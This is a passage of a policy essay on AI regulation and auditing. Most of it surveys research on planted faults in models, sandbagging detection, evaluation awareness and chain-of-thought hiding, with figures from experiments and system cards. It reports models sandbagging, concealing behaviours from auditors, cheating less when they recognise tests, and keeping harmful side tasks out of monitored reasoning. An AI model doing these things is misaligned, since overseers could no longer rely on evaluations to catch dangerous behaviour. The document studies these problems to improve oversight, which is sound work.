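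If the regulator allows only simple systems, it controls everything, but it gives up whatever accuracy a few variables cannot provide. If it allows complex systems and regulates the summary, it loses only where the lender's wishes differ from its own in ways that the summary misses. Let L be the lender's ideal prediction for each applicant and R the regulator's. Allowing complex systems is better for the regulator exactly when

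error(L − R) < error(R)

Here "error" means the average squared error left after the best linear fit on the available variables. A ban on complexity can therefore be the better policy only if the disagreement between the two sides is at least as hard to summarise as the regulator's ideal system.

Sometimes the two sides agree on the right prediction for each applicant and disagree only about which applicants matter most. A ban on flexible systems then only does harm. With enough data, a flexible system can predict well for everyone, but a simple one has to give up accuracy for some applicants to gain it for others, so the ban creates a conflict over which applicants to predict accurately.

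The regulator must also choose the variables in the summary. Many explanation tools select those that best describe a system's overall behaviour. Blattner and colleagues prove that a regulator does better with the variables that best describe the disagreement. Suppose a company worries that a manager's hiring software puts women at a disadvantage. A college degree may account for most of the variation in scores, but if career gaps distinguish female applicants from male ones, the company should ask how the software treats those gaps.

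They tested both results in a simulation with about 300,000 credit files and 518 variables. Each summary used five variables, and the simulated lender approved anyone with a predicted repayment probability of at least 85%.

| Rule for the lender | Majority approval rate minus minority rate (percentage points) | Average squared prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 4.55 | 0.0934 |
| Simple system with five variables | 1.79 | 0.1103 |
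| Complex system, general summary | 0.87 | 0.1025 |
| Complex system, targeted summary | 0.04 | 0.1031 |

With the targeted summary, the approval gap almost disappeared and predictions were still more accurate than the simple system's. The gap in the underlying scores shrank less, from 10.1 to 4.0 percentage points, so a lender with a different cut-off might still approve the two groups at different rates.

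The summary describes how predictions vary with applicants' characteristics, and a regulator could compute it without seeing the weights, by running the system on a representative set of applicants. These results therefore do not make a case for internal inspection. The regulator does have to know where its interests and the lender's diverge, and the theorems also assume that it knows the distribution of the data. Those assumptions are reasonable for a credit score, which is a single number calculated from a fixed list of variables, but much less so for a chatbot that accepts any text and may fail in ways nobody has thought of. An auditor of a chatbot can still apply the same principle by concentrating on places where the developer gains by cutting corners, instead of asking for a general account of how the model works.

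### The dispute over source code

Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) argue in *Accountable Algorithms* that publishing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that an automated decision process is fair. Transparency campaigners have often asked companies and public agencies to publish theirs.

Publishing a program's source code is often insufficient because even experts struggle to predict what a program will do by reading it. With machine learning, the code shows how the system learned but not the rule it learned from the data. Publishing the code also doesn't prove that an agency used it in a given case, so a traveller picked out for a search can still suspect that an official chose them on a whim. Disclosure can also expose private data or help tax cheats avoid an audit.

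Kroll and colleagues consider disclosure unnecessary where designers build in another kind of proof. For example, before making any decisions, an agency can publish a cryptographic commitment to its decision rule, which keeps the rule secret but makes any later change detectable. It can then use further cryptography to prove, without revealing the rule, that it applied the rule to a particular person. This shows that the agency applied the same rule to everyone, but Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that it does not show that the rule is a good one.

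Kim (2017), in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, replied that such tools cannot guarantee the absence of bias, because its causes often lie in broader social processes rather than in the code. A lender might prove that it applied the same rule to every applicant, even though the rule reflected discrimination in old loan records. To detect this, a regulator would have to look at who gets loans. Kim's objection therefore supports checking results, which does not require access to the weights.

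Advocates of deeper access, such as Casper and colleagues, can agree with most of what Kroll and colleagues say about source code. Machine-learning code omits the rule the system has learned, but the weights contain it, which is a reason to ask for more than code. Giving auditors access on the developer's servers also carries less risk of leaks than publication does. But auditors cannot simply read the rule from the weights, and only experiments can show how much access to the weights adds to ordinary testing.

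### Licensed private regulators

Hadfield and Clark doubt that governments can develop these tests and inspections. Clark works at Anthropic, an AI developer that their proposal would affect.

One proposal is for governments to set the outcomes they want and license private companies to achieve them. Developers would have to buy regulatory services from a licensed company, but could choose which one and switch between them. The licensed companies would compete on cost and efficiency rather than by being lenient, because a government could suspend or revoke the licence of any company that failed to deliver the required outcomes.

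The main argument for this scheme is that it would attract investment. Companies are spending billions on more capable AI and very little on methods of controlling it. Hadfield and Clark think public agencies are badly suited to inventing such methods, and that a guaranteed market would draw in engineers and capital. Elected governments would still decide how much risk is acceptable, a decision that Hadfield and Clark do not want to leave to developers or industry standards bodies.

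In their main example, the government wants to stop terrorists from using AI to make biological weapons. An expert group licenses companies that attack models to find weaknesses, provided their work justifies high confidence that a model would not give such help. But this example doesn't fit the scheme well. A government can judge a private regulator of self-driving cars by the accident rate, but it can't wait for biological attacks to judge a testing company. The expert group would have to evaluate the company's methods, which comes close to management-based regulation of the testing company and needs the kind of expertise that the meat inspectors lacked.

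Developers would also pay the companies that judge them. Coglianese and Lazer expect private certifiers to be at least slightly more lenient than government inspectors for this reason. Hadfield and Clark share this concern and cite the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and the weak oversight that preceded the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. They also concede that competition could fail if only two or three companies develop a given type of AI, and there are not many more frontier developers than that.

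A government could check testing companies without waiting for a disaster by giving them a mix of sound models and models with planted faults. It would record what share of the faulty models each company caught and what share of the sound ones it wrongly rejected. A regulator needs the same two rates to decide whether internal inspection is worth paying for.

### What an inspection is worth: an invented example

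Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5% of the models submitted to a regulator are faulty, and that releasing a faulty one does 1,000 units of harm. Behavioural tests catch 60% of faulty models and wrongly flag 5% of sound ones. Adding internal inspection raises these rates to 75% and 15%. The regulator blocks every flagged model, and blocking a sound one does 20 units of harm through needless delay.

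The value of inspection per model is the extra harm it prevents minus the cost of the extra false alarms:

0.05 × (0.75 − 0.60) × 1,000 − 0.95 × (0.15 − 0.05) × 20 = 7.5 − 1.9 = 5.6

The regulator should therefore pay up to 5.6 units per model for inspection. If only 1% of models are faulty, the calculation becomes

0.01 × 0.15 × 1,000 − 0.99 × 0.10 × 20 = 1.5 − 1.98 = −0.48

Inspection is then not worth doing even if it is free. For each additional faulty model caught, the regulator blocks 66 additional sound ones, at a cost of 1,320 units to prevent 1,000 units of harm. If 5% of models are faulty, it blocks only about 13. Free inspection breaks even when about 1.3% of models are faulty.

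Inspection can be worthwhile even when few models are faulty. If a faulty model did 10,000 units of harm, inspection would be worth about 13 units per model at a fault rate of 1%. The regulator could also respond to alarms less drastically. If only the inspection raised an alarm, the regulator could order a further test that cost 5 units and always gave the right answer. With the original level of harm and a fault rate of 1%, inspection would then be worth about 1 unit per model instead of doing more harm than good.

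The figure of 5.6 is based on the assumption that, without inspection, the regulator would release every model that passed its tests. At a fault rate of 5%, that policy leads to a loss of 20.95 units per model, of which 20 come from faults the tests miss. Refusing every model would reduce the loss to 19, if blocking a whole industry caused no more loss per model than a single false alarm. A regulator willing to refuse every model should pay no more than 3.65 for inspection, because inspection reduces the total loss to 15.35 before its price is counted. In practice, the price of an inspection varies widely, and the detection and false-alarm rates have to come from trials with planted faults.

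## Controlled experiments: finding faults planted in models

To measure how well an auditing method works, researchers train a fault into a model, give the model to auditors who don't know what the fault is, and compare the auditors' findings with the fault that was planted. Researchers need to know the fault in advance because an auditor who finds nothing in an ordinary model can't tell whether the model is sound or the method is weak. They call the models with planted faults "model organisms", after the animals that biologists breed for experiments.

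These experiments are the most direct test of Casper and colleagues' argument that black-box access is insufficient, because researchers can give the same models to auditors with different kinds of access.

### Searching for an unknown fault

For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 faulty models from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, with four versions for each of 14 behaviours. Some models constantly flatter the user, some slightly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions, and some respond to an impossible programming problem by writing code that only returns the answers the tests expect. For each behaviour, the researchers trained two versions on conversations that demonstrate it and two on invented documents that describe it. The models rarely admit to their behaviour when asked, and one version in each pair hides it more firmly than the other.

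The auditor was also an AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned the model under test, stopped after writing about 25,000 tokens, and then made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. Another AI model judged whether any of the guesses was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 16 of these investigations on each model with each of 13 sets of tools, more than 11,000 in total.

The investigator could always chat with the model, and in most runs it had one extra tool. Some tools use only inputs and outputs. They let the investigator write the opening words of the model's answer, have the model write the user's next message instead of its own, or have the model continue raw text outside the chat format. Other tools use the model's activations. A sparse autoencoder breaks them into a list of likely concepts, and an activation oracle is a second model trained to answer questions about them. Steering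 adds a fixed set of values to the activations to push the model towards, for example, honesty.

| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Raw text to continue, many varied prompts at once | 58.0% |
| Model writes the user's message, many varied prompts at once | 53.2% |
| Opening words supplied, many varied prompts at once | 51.6% |
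| Any of these three techniques, one prompt at a time | 34.5 to 35.0% |
| Records of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

With the three best tools, a helper model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts, and the investigator gets all the answers at once. The same techniques without the helper were no better than ordinary chat, so the gain came from the number and variety of prompts. None of this requires access to the weights, though two of the techniques depend on controlling the raw text the model receives.

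The five white-box tools helped with one of the four groups of models. Average success rose from 40.2% to 46.9% with models that had learned their behaviour from documents and hid it less firmly. The tools made almost no difference with models that had learned it from conversations and hid it less firmly, and they lowered success by 3 to 4 percentage points with the models that hid it more firmly. A regulator would not know in advance which group a new model resembles. The invented example in the previous section assumed that inspection raises the detection rate by 15 percentage points. If the rise is 6.7 points and the other numbers stay the same, the value of inspection falls from 5.6 units per model to about 1.5.

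A regulator also needs to know the false-alarm rate, which is how often each tool would lead an investigator to report a fault in a sound model. AuditBench does not provide this rate because all 56 of its models are faulty. The allowance of ten guesses is also generous, since a regulator who received ten suspicions, at most one or two of them correct, would have a lot of checking to do.

How well the best tool works also depends partly on how the researchers planted the faults. Having models continue raw text exposed more than 80% of the behaviours they had learned from documents, perhaps because it prompted them to write similar documents. It did much worse with models trained on conversations. With the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and hid the behaviour firmly, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026)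 reports that five black-box techniques never detected a planted loyalty until the auditors knew whom it served, an even worse result for testing.

Inspection tools have improved since Sheshadri and colleagues chose theirs. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a tool that turns activations into text. One copy of a model writes a description of an activation, a second copy tries to reconstruct the activation from the description, and training rewards descriptions that allow a close reconstruction. Anthropic tested the tool on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a single hidden motive behind dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe. Auditors had identified the motive before, but only by tracing the habits back to the training data that caused them. Auditors with the new tool identified it 12 to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for auditors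 with other inspection tools. The improvement is large, but they still failed at least 85% of the time. Anthropic also warns that the descriptions can be wrong and sometimes include invented details, so its researchers look for recurring themes and try to confirm them by other methods.

### Evidence that auditors miss or misuse

Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce good evidence without helping the investigator. They call this the tool-to-agent gap.

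When a tool did help, it gave the investigator ideas about what to ask. One model expressed scepticism about AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. The investigator identified this bias in 1 of 16 runs with ordinary chat and in 8 of 16 with the sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder listed concepts such as AI governance and criticism of government, which led the investigator to ask about AI policy.

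The same tool gave a relevant clue about a model that faked solutions to programming problems, listing concepts related to competitive programming. But the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code instead of checking whether the model's solutions worked. It is much easier to see that a clue fits a known answer than to work out the answer from the clue.

Investigators also ignored useful tools. In two thirds of the runs where they could have the model continue raw text one prompt at a time, they never did. Other tools distracted them, and those who read records of automated test conversations questioned the model about a third as often as those with ordinary chat. They also often pursued ideas from the records that had nothing to do with the planted behaviour. Steering models towards honesty was especially harmful because the models then often confessed to faults they did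 not have.

A regulator should test auditors together with their tools, because a tool's output can look informative without improving the audit. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that this gap may narrow as AI investigators become more capable, and Claude Haiku 4.5 was a small model.

An auditor can also reach a sound conclusion and cite evidence that does not support it. Yoo (2026), in *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, had a small language model, Qwen 2.5 7B, write 600 audit reports on 60 passages from AI laws and policies. Each report had to identify the important points in a passage, such as a duty or an exception, and cite evidence for them. Yoo varied only the evidence supplied with the passage, which was sometimes a selection of key sentences and sometimes the output of inspection tools applied to another small model, Gemma 2 2B, as it processed the passage. As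 a control, Yoo supplied internal evidence from a different passage for some reports, without telling the model writing them.

Reviewers scored 240 of the reports from 1 to 5. A high score is good in every column except the last.

| Evidence supplied with the passage | Correctness | Grounding in the passage | Usefulness | Misuse of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key sentences | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
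| Internal evidence | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| Both | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |
| Internal evidence from another passage | 3.63 | 2.67 | 2.63 | 5.00 |

Internal evidence alone barely changed correctness but made the reports much less closely tied to the passage. The misuse scores exaggerate the contrast because reviewers looked mainly for misuse of internal evidence, and reports based on key sentences had no internal evidence to misuse. Supplying both internal evidence and key sentences produced the most useful reports, but these packages contained about seven times as many items as the key sentences alone, so Yoo could not tell what caused the improvement.

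The most worrying result came from the control, in which the model was given internal evidence from another passage. Of the 60 control reports, 39 were largely correct but seriously misused the evidence. The model had evidently drawn its conclusions from the passage itself and then added irrelevant citations to them. Only 3 of the 39 reports included a warning that the evidence was weak. The model also cited the wrong evidence almost as often as the right evidence, 9.65 times per report compared with 10.13. A regulator who judged reports by how plausible they sounded or how much evidence they cited would not notice the problem.

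The task was unusual for internal inspection because the meaning of a law is in its text, and the activations of a small model processing that text can add little. An auditor looking for a hidden fault in a model has much more reason to look inside it, so the fall in grounding is weak evidence against inspection in general. Both models were also very small, and Yoo did not test human auditors. But regulators could adapt Yoo's control by occasionally sending an auditor internal evidence from the wrong system and seeing whether the auditor notices.

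### Detecting and removing sandbagging

A model sandbags when it performs below its true ability on a test. Sandbagging could defeat any rule that requires extra safeguards for models with dangerous abilities. A developer might train a model to sandbag, an attempt to remove dangerous knowledge might only hide it, or a capable model might underperform to serve a goal of its own.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. One team prepared five models, and a second team of three or four people had to work out which were sandbagging and on which tests. Two models, Cedar and Oak, performed at full strength only when the input contained a password, so the organisers could prove that the models had the ability. Cedar sandbagged on most of the tests, and Oak only on a set of hacking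 exercises. The other three models, Baobab, Maple and Yew, did not sandbag. For comparison, the auditors also had a weaker model that they knew was not sandbagging.

In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and apply probes. In the second phase, they had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. To classify a model correctly, they had to give a sandbagging model at least a 90% probability of sandbagging and a sound one no more than 50%.

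| Model | Truth | Auditors' probability of sandbagging, first phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | Sound | 92% | 92% |
| Cedar | Sandbagged on most tests | 25% | 96% |
| Maple | Sound | 91% | 49% |
| Oak | Sandbagged on hacking exercises | 93% | 49% |
| Yew | Sound | 95% | 95% |

The auditors classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Someone who tossed a coin for each model would get at least two right 81% of the time. After the first phase, the auditors were confident that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". Taylor and colleagues think the auditors probably exaggerated their probabilities because the rules rewarded confident answers.

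Reading transcripts misled the auditors more than it helped them. Cedar's mistakes looked like those of an ordinary weaker model. The auditors did find suspicious behaviour in Yew, but Yew was a copy of their own trusted comparison model, padded to look larger. They expected it to be more capable than it was, so they took its ordinary mistakes as deliberate. Changing the prompt was no more reliable, since even irrelevant prompts sometimes raised the scores of sound models.

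Probes worked better, giving clearly raised readings for deception on Cedar across many tests. Relying on them would have improved the auditors' answers somewhat, but the auditors had good reason to doubt them. On Baobab, the probes reacted to harmless habits such as using too many double negatives. On Oak, they detected no more deception when the model was sandbagging than when it had the password. Maple's readings looked high only because the auditors had compared them with too small a set of ordinary conversations. Srivastava's theoretical case for probes assumes that the tester knows how often a probe is wrong, and these auditors had no reliable way to find out.

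Training was the most effective method. The auditors repeatedly trained a copy of the model on one correct worked answer to a test question, then ran the test again. Cedar's scores rose above the level it reached with the password, which is how the auditors caught it. They ran out of time to try this on Oak's hacking exercises. When Taylor and colleagues tried it after the game, Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points.

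Models without planted faults sometimes improved after training too. Baobab gained 10 points on a set of difficult science questions, and the trusted comparison model gained 10 on a reasoning test. A rise after training therefore doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging. The size of the rise can also mislead, because the password raised Oak's score by only 13 points, close to the gains in the models without faults.

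A regulator deciding whether a model is dangerous may not need to know why its score rose after training, since other people who can train the model could bring out the ability too. The regulator could base its decision on the new score without settling whether the model had been sandbagging. In this game, being able to train the models helped more than being able to read their activations.

This approach was reliable only when the auditors trained the model on the same kind of task as the test. Training on other tasks usually restored Cedar's performance but not that of Oak, which sandbagged on only one kind. The approach also requires correct worked answers, which may not exist for open-ended tasks such as planning research. Taylor and colleagues warn that models with a password may be easier to restore than a model that sandbags for reasons of its own and resists retraining.

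The game also involved only one team of auditors and a handful of models. In an earlier trial with simpler models, the auditors identified one of two sandbagging models in 40 person-hours and did not wrongly flag any others. The results therefore do not give a reliable detection rate for any of the methods.

### Training models to report their own faults

Auditors can also use training to make a model describe its faults. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) used hundreds of copies of Llama 3.3 70B, each with a known planted behaviour, to train a single small add-on that makes a copy state its behaviour when asked. They then attached it to models that had not been used in the training.

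On the AuditBench models, an investigator with the add-on found 59% of the behaviours, compared with 53% for the next best tool and 44% for the best white-box tool. The add-on's lead over prompting may be smaller, because Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for their best prompting tool. But the gap between training a model and reading its activations is wide, as it was in the sandbagging game.

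Shenoy and colleagues also attached the add-on to Cedar and Oak. The two models reported some form of sandbagging in 33.0% of their answers, compared with 15.8% for AuditBench models that did not sandbag. Neither model described what it was really doing. If one model in 20 sandbags, a single answer reporting sandbagging would raise the probability that the model sandbags from 5% to about 10%. That would justify further tests but not a refusal to approve the model. Collecting many answers would help, but two sandbagging models are too few to show how much these rates vary between models.

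The add-on works only with models derived from the one it was built for, so each new base model would need its own set of faulty copies. It also works less well on faults that were already in the base model when the add-on was trained. For two behaviours, the share of answers that described the fault fell from 22–26% to 8–10%. A regulator assessing a new frontier model could face this problem, because the model's faults may date from its original training.

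Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, built a different add-on that detected all seven behaviours they planted. Shenoy and colleagues' version missed some of the seven and consistently reported wrong ones in their place. The newer add-on requires the model's training data as well as the model, so a regulator using it would also have to ask for process evidence.

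### Planted faults and natural faults

The scores in these experiments may not carry over to faults that arise by accident. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted three harmless habits, such as mentioning submarines in any military discussion, in small models of about 1 billion weights. They used several planting methods and adjusted each so that the habit was about equally strong, but how easily inspection tools found the habit still depended heavily on the method. An activation oracle identified it 41.1% of the time on average in one group of models and 16.3% in another. A method designed to resemble ordinary training often produced habits that were especially hard to find. The tools also tended to do best when they could compare the model with a version from before the habit was planted, which a regulator may not have.

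Planting a fault can also damage a model in ways that affect the result. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) re-examined two published sets of faulty models and found that some had become noticeably worse at ordinary conversation. In those sets, one common inspection tool worked better on the less damaged models, so experiments with badly damaged models may understate what inspection can do.

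They then audited 163 models with planted biases in medical reasoning, such as choosing a lower dose for Asian patients. All three white-box tools helped the auditor find racial bias, but steering made age bias harder to find. Less damaged models revealed more about a racial bias but less about a gender bias. Audits without white-box tools succeeded mainly where the model's written reasoning mentioned the bias.

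A regulator can reasonably reject an auditor who misses obvious planted faults. But it should not assume that an auditor who finds 60% of planted faults will find 60% of natural ones, or that the best tool for one kind of fault will be best for another.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested inspection tools on behaviour that nobody had planted. They ran models on tens of thousands of prompts, many from real conversations, and had an AI investigator pick out unexpected behaviour, then edit the prompts to find the cause. In one case, the model Gemma 3 27B had to explain a short program containing a function whose inputs were named "max" and "min". In 26 of 30 attempts, it misstated the range of numbers the function could return. When the investigator renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the model made the mistake once in 30 attempts, which showed that the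 names had misled it. Editing prompts in this way is a purely behavioural test, and a complete investigation costs about $1 to $2.

The researchers used these results to score three tools that read activations, including activation oracles and sparse autoencoders. They showed another AI model a conversation and a proposed edit, and asked it to predict whether the edit would change the behaviour. None of the tools made its predictions more accurate. This held for both models they examined and for predictors from three companies. One of the tools, activation oracles, came from earlier work that Karvonen had led.

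Karvonen and colleagues suggest why the same tools do well with planted faults. If researchers train a model to keep a secret word, its activations may represent that word even during an unrelated conversation, so an auditor can look for concepts that seem out of place. But the cause of a natural behaviour is usually in the prompt, where the auditor can already see it. The tools tended to pick up both the cause and the behaviour without showing that one led to the other. The tool that turns activations into text stated the connection for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the model's behaviour.

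Karvonen and colleagues tested only causes that an auditor can check by editing the prompt, and the tools they used could read activations but not alter them. Auditors most need inspection when editing the prompt cannot reveal the cause, for example when a model may have behaved well because it suspected a test but did not mention this in its reasoning. The researchers did not test such cases, but they count their result as evidence against relying on the tools there, because the tools did not help even with questions whose answers they could check.

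## Measurements on frontier models that recognise tests

A model can behave well in a test because it has recognised the test. This ability, called evaluation awareness, makes a good result weaker evidence of how the model behaves in real use. Some diesel cars' emissions results were worthless because the cars' software recognised the tests. Similarly, a model that always refuses to help an attacker and one that refuses only when it sees signs of a test will both pass. Santos-Grueiro (2026) argues in *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* that no finite amount of behavioural evidence can distinguish two such models if tests differ recognisably from real use.

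A bad result is usually still evidence of a problem when a model recognises the test, but there are exceptions. In one of Anthropic's biology tests, a version of its model Claude Mythos 5 that had been trained not to refuse requests justified helping partly by noting that the task looked like an evaluation. A model that reasons this way could appear more willing to do harm in tests than it would be in real use.

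### Recognising a test, mentioning it and acting on it

A model may recognise a test without saying so, and even when it does say so, its behaviour may be unaffected. In an example from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5, released in June, the model found that a prescription for ten times the normal dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, was about to be dispensed with no pharmacist on duty. In its written reasoning, it called the situation "a classic agentic safety test", considered what the correct behaviour would be, and decided to alert someone but not to intervene. The transcript shows that the model recognised the test, but not whether it would have acted differently if it had believed that a patient was in danger.

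It is harder to establish that a model has recognised a test when its reasoning doesn't mention it. In an earlier test, Mythos Preview played an assistant at a fictional credit union, and a user hinted at suicide. The model offered details of crisis lines, and its reasoning dealt only with the user's distress. But Anthropic's tool for translating activations into text produced the phrase "This is an AI safety test scenario".

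Anthropic used this translator to estimate how often Mythos Preview recognised tests during automated audits, in which another AI model plays the user. It first removed conversations that openly mentioned testing, then applied the translator just before each of the model's replies. It found no sign of awareness in 83.0% of replies and ambiguous signs in 9.4%. Another 6.5% showed awareness only in the activations, 0.8% only in words, and 0.3% in both.

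Apollo Research reasonably cites the 6.5% and 0.8% figures as evidence that written reasoning misses most evaluation awareness. But the model said it suspected a test in 1.1% of replies, and the translator clearly detected awareness in only about a quarter of those. An assessor who relied on the translator alone would have missed most of these cases, although in some of the missed cases the model may have recognised the test only after it started writing.

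### What happens when researchers remove the awareness

The rates above do not show whether awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour. To find out, researchers have to alter that awareness and keep the test the same.

In experiments on o3 by Apollo Research and OpenAI, removing the model's reasoning about tests raised its rate of covert rule-breaking from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such reasoning lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. The starting rates differed, so the sizes of the two effects are not directly comparable, but the changes in opposite directions are good evidence that reasoning about tests made o3 behave better. A regulator who saw only the 13.2% figure would have seriously underestimated how often o3 covertly breaks rules when it doesn't reason about a test.

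Anthropic altered activations in an early version of Mythos Preview because editing the text cannot remove awareness that a model never puts into words. It recorded the model's activations on prompts about an agent that recognises a test and on similar prompts about an agent that does not. The difference gave a pattern associated with recognising tests, which Anthropic suppressed during the audits. It did the same with patterns for being monitored and for behaving differently when observed. As a control, it used patterns from irrelevant pairs of sentences, such as one about a train arriving and another about a train leaving.

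Suppressing the three relevant patterns moderately increased misbehaviour. The largest rise was in cooperation with users who wanted to misuse the model. Deception rose slightly, but no conversation scored above 4 out of 10 for it, and power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. The irrelevant patterns had smaller effects or no clear effect. Even with its awareness suppressed, the model misbehaved less than Anthropic's earlier Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without any suppression. A regulator using those models as a benchmark would have had no reason to change its decision about this one.

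The same experiment on Mythos 5 gave a less convincing result. Anthropic used 200 scenarios, chosen to include many in which the model tended to mention tests, and applied the suppression at a tenth of the earlier strength to avoid damaging the model's answers. Suppressing the pattern for behaving differently when observed made the model mention tests less and misbehave more. Suppressing the pattern for being monitored increased misbehaviour without clearly reducing mentions of tests. Suppressing the pattern for taking part in a test had no effect distinguishable from the controls.

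Some of the irrelevant patterns affected misbehaviour about as much as the best of the relevant ones, so part of the rise may have come simply from disturbing the model. Anthropic also warns that the patterns may carry other meanings. For example, the pattern for taking part in a test may make the model friendlier and more conversational, which could itself make it more compliant.

In the conversations that changed most, Mythos 5 often noted a problem while reasoning and then went ahead anyway. Anthropic suggests that recognising a test may do more to make the model act on its concerns than to make it notice them. If so, a regulator should not take a model's written concerns as a sign that it will behave carefully in real use.

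### How well the internal readings hold up

Nobody has an independent record of when a model has recognised a test, so Anthropic can check the translator's readings only indirectly. It ran the translator on about 2,700 of Mythos Preview's replies from its staff's real programming sessions, and the output indicated test awareness in seven of them, or roughly 0.3%. That is a low false-alarm rate, but it may not apply to the audits, where scenarios such as a request for weapons-grade uranium differ greatly from routine programming.

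For Mythos 5, Anthropic compared the translator with a set of probes and with the model's own estimate. At the end of each conversation, it asked the model how likely it was, from 0 to 1, that the conversation had been an artificial test. All three measures were higher for tests than for real programming sessions, and higher for scenarios that another model had rated as suspicious. But they agreed only weakly. Anthropic says they may capture different aspects of awareness or may be noisy.

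These checks don't rule out that the tools detect strangeness rather than recognition of a test. The audit scenarios were generally stranger than the programming sessions, so a tool that reacted to anything odd would pass both checks. A better check would use real conversations as odd and serious as the audit scenarios, but Anthropic says it has no reliable source of them.

Asking a model at the end of a conversation whether it was being tested requires only black-box access. This may overstate awareness, because the model might not realise it was in a test until someone asks. Still, the two internal measures disagree too much for a regulator to treat either as the correct answer and the question as a rough substitute.

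### Newer models

Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 with a different measure of evaluation awareness. An AI investigator with internal tools reviewed each audit transcript, and an AI judge scored the transcript 6 or more out of 10 if the model's awareness appeared to shape a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts reached that score, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. These figures can't be compared with the 6.5% for Mythos Preview, because that earlier measure counted single replies and did not require a link to a choice.

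The increase suggests that the problem is growing, but cheema objects that Anthropic published little or nothing on how awareness changed the model's behaviour. Regulators can't tell from the 43% figure whether the model would have made worse choices if it had been unaware of the test, or how much worse. They need an estimate of that difference to decide how far to discount the test results.

Outsiders can obtain some of this evidence with an ordinary prompt. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an experiment, which it calls tentative, on Fable 5.2, which is Mythos 5.2 with stronger safeguards. The model cheated in 34% of attempts at a task that gave it an opportunity to do so. With one added line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, it cheated in 7%. The same line reduced cheating by the previous version, Fable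 5.1, only from 57% to 53%.

The experiment covered only one task, and telling a model about a test is not the same as the model silently suspecting one. But the effect was much larger than in most of Anthropic's suppression experiments, it seems. The experiment also took only a couple of days and needed no access to the model's internals, so a regulator could run it on every new model.

### When training changes the written reasoning

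A model's written reasoning is the easiest evidence of evaluation awareness to collect, and it often reveals cheating too, but its value depends on how the developer trained the model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not used for any product, in which a penalty for shortcuts (ways of earning credit for a task without doing it properly) was accidentally applied to the model's reasoning as well as its answers.

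According to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning during the run, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run in which the reasoning was hidden from the penalty, the model discussed shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning.

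This could mislead a regulator. As a rough calculation, suppose the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26% as the features that indicate them, from 100 to 126. The number the model mentioned would fall from about 89 to 80, while the number it didn't mention would rise from 11 to 46. A regulator who counted only the mentioned shortcuts would report an improvement of about 10%.

After this training, the model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts, so reading its reasoning was worthwhile. But the regulator can't treat a lack of admissions as reassuring without knowing whether training penalised them. Finding this out requires process evidence, such as records of what the graders could see during training.

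Prompting can also make the reasoning less informative. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 ordinary tasks, each paired with a harmful side task that the model had to complete without making an AI monitor suspicious. When the monitor could read its reasoning, the model almost never succeeded, because it nearly always mentioned the side task there, despite instructions not to. When the monitor could see only its outputs, the model succeeded 14.4% of the time. Anthropic then searched for a prompt that would keep the side task out of the reasoning, and the success rate with readable reasoning rose to 9.2%. The model could therefore hide much more than it did by default.

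### Apollo's case for white-box access

Apollo Research argues that evaluators should now assume that models are always aware of being tested and that this materially affects any black-box result. It wants outside evaluators to have access to raw reasoning, fine-tuning, activations and versions with fewer safeguards. Where a developer suppresses test awareness in its own tests, Apollo wants outsiders to be able to do the same. Apollo tests models for the leading developers before release and would benefit from the access it recommends, so its argument should be checked closely, though its experience also makes it well placed to know what evaluators lack.

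The evidence supports some of these requests better than others. The o3 experiment shows most clearly that awareness of being tested changes behaviour, and it required editing the model's reasoning but not access to its activations. Apollo argues for access to activations because models may recognise a test without saying so. The Mythos experiments suggest that such awareness exists and sometimes affects behaviour, but the measured effects were modest in Mythos Preview and hard to distinguish from the controls in Mythos 5.

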